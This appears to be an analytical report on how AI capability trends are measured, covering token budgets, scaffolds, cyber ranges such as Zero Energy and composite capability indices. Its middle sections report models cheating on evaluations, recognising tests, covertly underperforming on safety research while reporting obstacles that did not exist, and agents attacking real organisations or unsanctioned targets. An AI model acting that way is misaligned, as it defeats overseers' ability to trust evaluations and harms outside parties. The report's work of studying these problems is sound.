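Models can solve some tasks with a large token budget that they fail with a small one. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling.

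A single long run is fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they repeat many tasks several times. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found that 20 runs cut off at one million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, whereas the full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens. But short runs poorly predicted which new tasks a new model would solve, and those are the tasks that extend its time horizon.

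Low token limits reduce scores most on long tasks. AISI found that, on its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a person needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks without affecting short ones, so some failures on the longest tasks reflect the limit rather than the model's ability.

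The effect of a larger token budget varies by subject. McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cyber security, giving all six the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets on software, mathematics and expert-knowledge questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

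McFadyen and colleagues also let agents submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the runs they told the agent whether each answer was correct. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark. Such a score measures the chance that the agent eventually finds the right answer, which is useful for tasks with a built-in check, such as finding a hidden string, but less useful for work where nobody can tell the agent that it is wrong.

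METR (2026) concludes from curves of this kind that the raw score is good enough when extra spending barely changes it, but that the measure has to take spending into account when the score keeps rising.

### Effects on the trend

Testing conditions rarely change every model's horizon by the same factor, so they usually change the doubling time too. The table shows two invented cases, each with two models released 12 months apart.

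| Conditions | Horizon of older model | Horizon of newer model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small token budget for both | 1 hour | 4 hours | 6 months |
| Large token budget for both | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 4 months |
| Old scaffold for the older model, improved scaffold for the newer | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 months |
| Improved scaffold for both | 2 hours | 8 hours | 6 months |

In the first case, the large budget lengthens the older model's horizon by half and triples the newer model's. Testers who use only the small budget therefore miss a third of the doublings. AISI's cyber results at its two token budgets show the same pattern.

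In the second case, the testers improved their scaffold during the year. That accounts for one of the three apparent doublings, so the result overstates how fast the models improved. It may still fairly describe what people could do with AI at each date, since nobody had the improved scaffold when the older model came out. Models and agents, which combine a model with a scaffold, can improve at different rates, so a doubling time for one can't be used for the other.

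Both biases can affect the same chart. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model, which brings its results closer to the model's best performance, but the trend may then partly reflect growing skill at elicitation. AISI's low token limit has the opposite effect. The published results do not show which effect is larger.

Testers could remove much of the second bias by rerunning old models whenever they change their methods, but this is often impractical. When METR changed its suite and testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed large changes to the way they use tools, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

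### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or breaks its rules. AISI's use of the word doesn't imply an intent to deceive. Common kinds of cheating were searching the internet for solutions and probing the testing software for the answer.

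All five models in AISI's analysis tried to cheat in some runs on cyber tasks. The most publicized rate, 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, appears in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. These rates are minimums because AISI used a second language model to flag the attempts, and it may have missed some.

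When a model cheats on some runs, its score depends on how testers count them. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, solves the task properly in 50 and gets the answer by cheating in 14. Its success rate is 64% if the testers don't notice the cheating, 50% if they count it as failure, and 58% if they discard those runs. If models cheat at different rates, the counting method could therefore change their ranking.

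AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Manual review is reasonable protection against obvious cheating, but AISI expects detection to become harder as models improve. Asking the model is not a substitute, since models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In the United States, CAISI also found agents cheating and built a tool to search its old transcripts for more cases. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

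OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. However, AISI reports that in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests are different, so both results may be correct, but OpenAI's 0% is not a reason to stop checking transcripts.

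### Recognising a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and in a few of the runs AISI reviewed in 2025, they then acted differently. Signs of this recognition have since become more common. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made Apollo's own tests less informative. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's November successor showed still more signs of recognising tests.

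A model recognising that it is being tested is a greater problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Recognising a test doesn't by itself enable a model to solve a cyber task that is beyond it, but it could lower a capability score if the model responds by making less effort.

### Underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. AISI confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier, can do this when told to. In 2025, it was still unclear whether they did it unprompted. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no stated intent to underperform in any model's written reasoning.

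If the monitor missed nothing and the 2,700 runs were independent, finding no cases would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of stated intent was below about 0.11%. That was reassuring about the models of the time, but AISI pointed out that models might underperform in ways its monitors could not detect.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a test of GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed in August that the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist when they used it for safety research. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research.

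Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, so treating the lower score as a measure of ability would underestimate the model by more than a third. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same in both versions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes how the gap changed as OpenAI excluded different runs.

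| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where the reasoning stated an intent to withhold help covertly | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where the reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

In the third row, removing the runs with a stated intent closed only 0.3 points of the gap, so a search for such statements would have missed nearly all of the underperformance. The finding from AISI's earlier review of its 2025 transcripts still holds, but it no longer supports the broader conclusion that a model without a stated intent is doing its best.

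The last row suggests that ethical doubts contributed to the shortfall, but it doesn't prove this, because runs with doubts may also have differed in other ways, such as the kind of task. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to influence decisions about its release. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes Marcus Williams on the results. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds the tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. If he is right, the model isn't sandbagging strategically, though the effect on its score is the same.

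When OpenAI added a request to be careful, the gap grew by half. A tester who includes such a request as a harmless precaution could therefore lower a score.

OpenAI's experiment covered coding tasks in AI research, so it doesn't show that AISI's cyber or biology scores are too low. But AISI's tasks involve attacks and dangerous materials, which could plausibly raise similar doubts. If only the newest models hold back this way, trends that include them will understate growth. Evaluators could check for this by describing the same task to models in different ways, as OpenAI did.

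### Cyber tests after July 2026

AISI changed its testing conditions after an incident in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, stopped all related evaluations within about an hour and disclosed the incident in August.

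AISI has since resumed testing on simulated networks and published new results in December. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It also announced finer network controls, monitoring during runs, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Other organisations tightened their rules too. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them with new safeguards at the end of August. In October, three US agencies recommended that evaluators limit agents to an approved list of network connections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

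These changes make results from before and after the summer harder to compare, and their net effect could be to raise or lower scores. Without open internet access, an agent may be unable to download a useful tool, which lowers its score, but it also can't look up the solution. If a monitor stops a run early, an agent that would have succeeded later may fail. Repairing impossible tasks raises scores.

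The break mainly affects the simulated networks, because AISI's other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. AISI's doubling times come from the separate suite of short cyber tasks, so the new internet rules probably have little effect on them. AISI could measure the effect on the simulated network results by running at least one older model under both sets of conditions.

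## Simulated networks as a test beyond the task suites

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. Ranges stayed hard for a while after models had nearly saturated AISI's suite of short cyber tasks. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range, the first time AISI used it. Ranges are better evidence than short tasks of what a model could do in a real attack, but they don't give a rate of progress.

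### What a range measures

Each capture-the-flag task tests a specific skill in isolation. AISI pointed out in April 2026 that a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, and takes human experts many hours, days or weeks. The attacker has to plan a route, use what earlier steps revealed, and find another way when something fails. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix their own errors.

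AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. It moved to custom ranges because these challenges were unrealistic and too simple, and they poorly represented how defenders monitor a network (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

Long attacks are hard even for a reliable model because the chance of at least one error grows with each step. If an attack has n steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p^n. If it can notice a failed step and try once more, its chance at each step rises to 1 − (1 − p)². The table shows the results for 32 steps.

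| Success rate per step | Whole attack, no second tries | Whole attack, one second try per step |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6% | 48% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

The calculation assumes that steps are independent and mistakes are reversible, which is often untrue. But it shows why recovering from errors matters so much, and how a modest improvement on single steps can turn almost certain failure into regular success.

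### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In 2025, AI agents were much weaker at long attacks than at short tasks. The training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI and human teams that April. AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

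The Last Ones, an AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI left a route for the model to find. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for its short tasks, and found in May that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues scored partial progress as the share of the 32 steps completed, but the agents learned only whether they had finished.

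An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI published new results that included a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
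| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 26% to 88% with 6 successes in 10, and about 7% to 65% with 3 in 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved, because no model had solved it before. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, yet models found it harder than the 32-step range. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come before the control system, so their failures are weak evidence about their skill with industrial equipment.

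Both ranges were easier than most real targets. The models started with access to the network, faced no defenders or defensive software, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI planned to add defensive software and real-time responses to attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argued that models might soon saturate ranges of passive, vulnerable systems, and called for tests with active defenders.

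### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has many standard defensive measures, including a specially protected workstation for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI planted no attack route for the models to find, and the NCSC's review had not found a complete one.

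The range took five months to design, build and secure. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They started on a machine attached to the network, without login details, and received no instructions beyond the goal. AISI published these results, which describe typical successful runs:

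| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. That is about 29 times the limit AISI sets for its short tasks, so that limit would have stopped a typical run early.

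GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower bound is 76%. These results don't show which model succeeds more often, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half the time and money.

Headlines mostly reported the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median time, and cost about $50. Some news reports also contrasted those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing the test with building it, not AI attackers with human ones.

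AISI also noted that the two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because, as AISI accepts, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### What the test left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as is usual in tests of ability, so the results don't show what the public can do with either model. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for riskier cyber requests.

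The network had automatic defences, but no person or AI system responded to the attack, so AISI had added only the first of the two improvements it planned in April. Some of the protections built into Windows were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems had no security updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. This gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it could make the attack harder or easier.

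The most serious problem was a mistake in the network's configuration, which AISI's own checks had missed. It let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, as they should have had to. The models still had no login details, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing the starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning that an attacker already has a foothold.

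This affects the claim that the models found a route where the reviewers had found none. The NCSC reviewed the network as designed, whereas the models attacked one with an extra opening, so the result doesn't show that the models could have got through the intended design from outside. The comparison between models is less affected, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI will test the two stages separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

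The mistake also matters for OpenAI's safety rating. OpenAI assigns its highest cyber risk level, Critical, to a model that meets either of two conditions. One is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end against hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI thinks the results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. The results are strong evidence that the models can devise their own attack, but weaker evidence that they can carry one out from beginning to end, since they skipped much of the first stage.

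"Hardened" has no fixed meaning either. Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, concludes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This finding is compatible with AISI's result, because Zero Energy had some protections switched off and nobody defending it.

On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. On tasks about finding and exploiting weaknesses, it scored 100%, compared with 85% for Sol. Zero Energy did not test whether a model can avoid detection by a security team, and that may be where the newer model has improved least.

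### A floor for ability

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a range that a model always solves cannot measure the model's limit. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI also took the models' new behaviour as a sign that they can probably do more than its tests have shown.

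These are good reasons to treat the result as a minimum for what the models can do in a network like this one. They could do worse against real companies, because live defenders, working safeguards and having to start from outside the network would all make an attack harder, by an amount the test does not measure.

Defensive work on a real system provides some evidence. AISI's staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, and AISI reports finding and fixing several real problems. The models' skill at finding weaknesses was not limited to simulations, but they worked alongside people, so this doesn't show that they could attack such a system alone.

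The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. But he wrote that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team.

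Haigh's reasoning depends on how secure ordinary networks are. He noted that the Zero Energy range may be more secure than many of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. If so, a company with unpatched, exposed systems could be an easier target than the range, even allowing for the configuration mistake. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone reacts in time.

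He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, partly because he expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. He also advised them to take systems off the internet where possible, fix weaknesses within hours, monitor continuously, and replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can patch. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but considered it more urgent.

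### Why ranges give no doubling time

Between April and November, the best published result went from 3 completions in 10 attempts on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a hardened one. This is clear evidence of progress, but for several reasons it cannot be converted into a rate.

AISI said in May that it left ranges out of its time horizons because there were very few. It had two then, and a third makes little difference. With so few, a single unusually easy or hard range, or a single configuration mistake, can change the overall result.

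The ranges also lack a common scale of difficulty. Calculating a time horizon requires human completion times, and AISI's estimate of "hours, days, or weeks" for real attacks is far too imprecise for that. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much. If Zero Energy would take an expert twice as long, the move from one range to the other is one doubling in seven months; if it would take 20 times as long, the move is 4.3 doublings, or one every 1.6 months. Both calculations assume that the two models were equally reliable on their respective ranges, which they weren't.

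Counting steps doesn't solve this problem, as the seven-step Cooling Tower shows. Within a single range, the share of steps completed is useful for comparing models that don't finish, but one step may be much harder than the next.

A complete attack is scored only as solved or not solved, which can make steady progress look sudden. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the next model solved it every time. On Irregular's short tasks, the same two models scored 94% and 100% for attacks on simulated networks. In a long chain of steps, a difference of that size can decide whether a model usually finishes. The jump therefore shows that models have passed an important threshold, but their underlying skill may have improved more gradually.

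Time and cost are continuous measures, so they could in principle be used to estimate a trend. The median cost of a solution fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But this compares only two models from one company, and the cost depends on both OpenAI's prices and the models' efficiency. AISI plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy, which would allow more such comparisons.

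Irregular is working on the missing scale of difficulty. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* extends an existing scoring system from single tasks to whole operations, which can take an expert weeks or months. These scores could help evaluators order ranges by difficulty. To estimate a doubling time, evaluators would still need to know how scores relate to human working time and have enough ranges to fit a curve.

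## Composite indices and the claim that progress has sped up

Evaluators can't yet say how much harder one cyber range is than another. For ordinary benchmarks, composite indices estimate each test's difficulty from the results. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own versions. In November 2026 METR concluded, partly from Anthropic's version, that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

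### One scale for models and tests

A plain average of test scores would be a poor index, because models take different tests, and 60% on a hard one may be a better result than 90% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, with a method similar to the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian later applied to METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

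expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve, C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. If several models take both test A and test B and do worse on B, the fit gives B a higher difficulty. Epoch can then compare a new model that took only B with an old one that took only A. Scores near 0 or 100% do little to separate models, so Epoch includes a model in the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

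The slope determines how much a gain in ECI raises the score on a given test. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4):

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them and halving the slopes. The data therefore can't determine a zero or a unit. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 0 and 100, every gain would be five times as large in points. The 15% difference between the two models' scores therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5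 is 15% more capable in any useful sense, and Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number".

Comparisons of speed don't depend on these choices, just as one room can warm up twice as fast as another even though 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. "Twice as fast" on the ECI means that the trend line rises twice as many points per year, not that models have become twice as capable or answer twice as many questions correctly. Each point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by e^α, where α varies by benchmark. A gain of 14 points roughly triples the odds on WeirdML and raises them 19-fold on ARC-AGI. A gain of 28 points raises them about ninefold on WeirdML and 360-fold on ARC-AGI.

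Epoch's formula for the ECI rests on the assumption that equal gains in the logarithm of the odds are equal gains in capability, at the top of the scale as well as the bottom. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different curve could stretch or compress the upper end of the scale, which would strengthen or weaken an apparent acceleration.

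### The first speed-up, in 2024

Epoch AI had already found one acceleration before METR went to Anthropic. It reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that progress had sped up by 90%.

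In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI checked four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fit the trends best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no change of pace. Epoch suggests this is because training has not focused on conditions like WeirdML's, where models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

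### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch AI*, the internal and public data overlap too little for AECI scores to be directly comparable with Epoch's.

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes its main measurement, that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

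Unreleased models account for part of this figure. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

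METR's overall conclusion is a judgment that also draws on other evidence. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, but the team still disagrees, according to the text of the assessment in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

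METR also thinks that AI itself causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although it calls this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, it would be improving them 1.06 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the effects of AI and the other causes add up separately, which they may not, since a researcher with more computing power can also make more use of AI.

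Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave much higher estimates of AI's effect, rating themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without it. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that took little effort to answer, and because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, notes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. But METR also said the August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating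 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the company had reached the threshold. Anthropic has since said that it has, citing its expectations for future models as well as its current pace.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed material, and the conclusions did depend on it.

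Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

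Outsiders can read the AECI result and its interval but can't inspect the internal tests behind it, and they have even less evidence about what caused the speed-up. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. Even full access might not have settled the matter, since METR reports that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. The finding that Anthropic's scores rose faster is therefore better supported than the 80% share, which is best treated as well-informed opinion.

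### Index points and doubling times

OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That is 17% more than Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024. The indices may use different tests and the periods differ, so this is at most weak evidence of a recent speed-up.

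Changing the end date alone can produce a gap of that size. On Epoch's public scale, OpenAI's best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 16.5 points a year. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July, which did not raise the best score, so extending the period to its release lowers the rate to 12.7 points a year.

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb for turning points into task lengths: among the models METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. This gives:

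doubling time in months = 12 × 5 / (points per year)

The last two columns show how much the answer depends on the rule.

| Index and period | Points per year | 5 points per doubling | 4 points per doubling | 6 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, since September 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months | 3.4 months | 5.1 months |
| OpenAI, since August 2025 | 16.4 | 3.7 months | 2.9 months | 4.4 months |

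The 4.3 months from Epoch's trend almost equals the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's 80% horizons for frontier models since September 2024. The calculation is nearly circular, so the match isn't independent confirmation. A doubling every 4.2 months is 2.9 doublings a year, and dividing Epoch's 14 points a year by 2.9 gives 4.9 points per doubling. The five-point rule is therefore roughly the ratio of the two trends, so applying it to one trend returns the other. OpenAI's 3.7 months has the further problem that a point on its internal index may not be the same size as a point on Epoch's.

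A better test would be to predict the horizons of models that weren't used to set the rule. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier suite. Naam himself thinks such conversions badly overstate what models achieve in real work. OpenAI's and Google's internal records of real work show far shorter task lengths.

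### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

Anthropic may partly have been catching up. On Epoch's scale, Claude Opus 4.1 was 5.6 points behind GPT-5 when both came out in August 2025, but by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any public model. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while, for instance by adopting methods its rivals have already shown to work. Epoch's scores allow a rough comparison of Anthropic's rate of improvement with the frontier's, using the best model available at the start and end of each period.

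| | Late February 2024 to late September 2025 | Late September 2025 to early June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best public model | 12.9 points a year | 22.4 points a year | 1.7 |
| Best public model from any company | 14.8 points a year | 18.0 points a year | 1.2 |

Progress in Anthropic's public models sped up considerably, even on an index that Anthropic doesn't control, but progress at the frontier as a whole sped up much less. The exact ratios are unreliable, partly because the second period ends on the day Fable 5 set a record, which inflates the later rate. If the period ends in late July instead, when Fable 5 still held the record, the ratios fall to 1.5 for Anthropic and 1.0 for the frontier. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score is also more than six points wide, which equals nearly half a year of progress at the usual rate on Epoch's index.

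METR accepts that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, METR says this may be because Anthropic was catching up, or because it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. She also reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Naam still attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to catching up.

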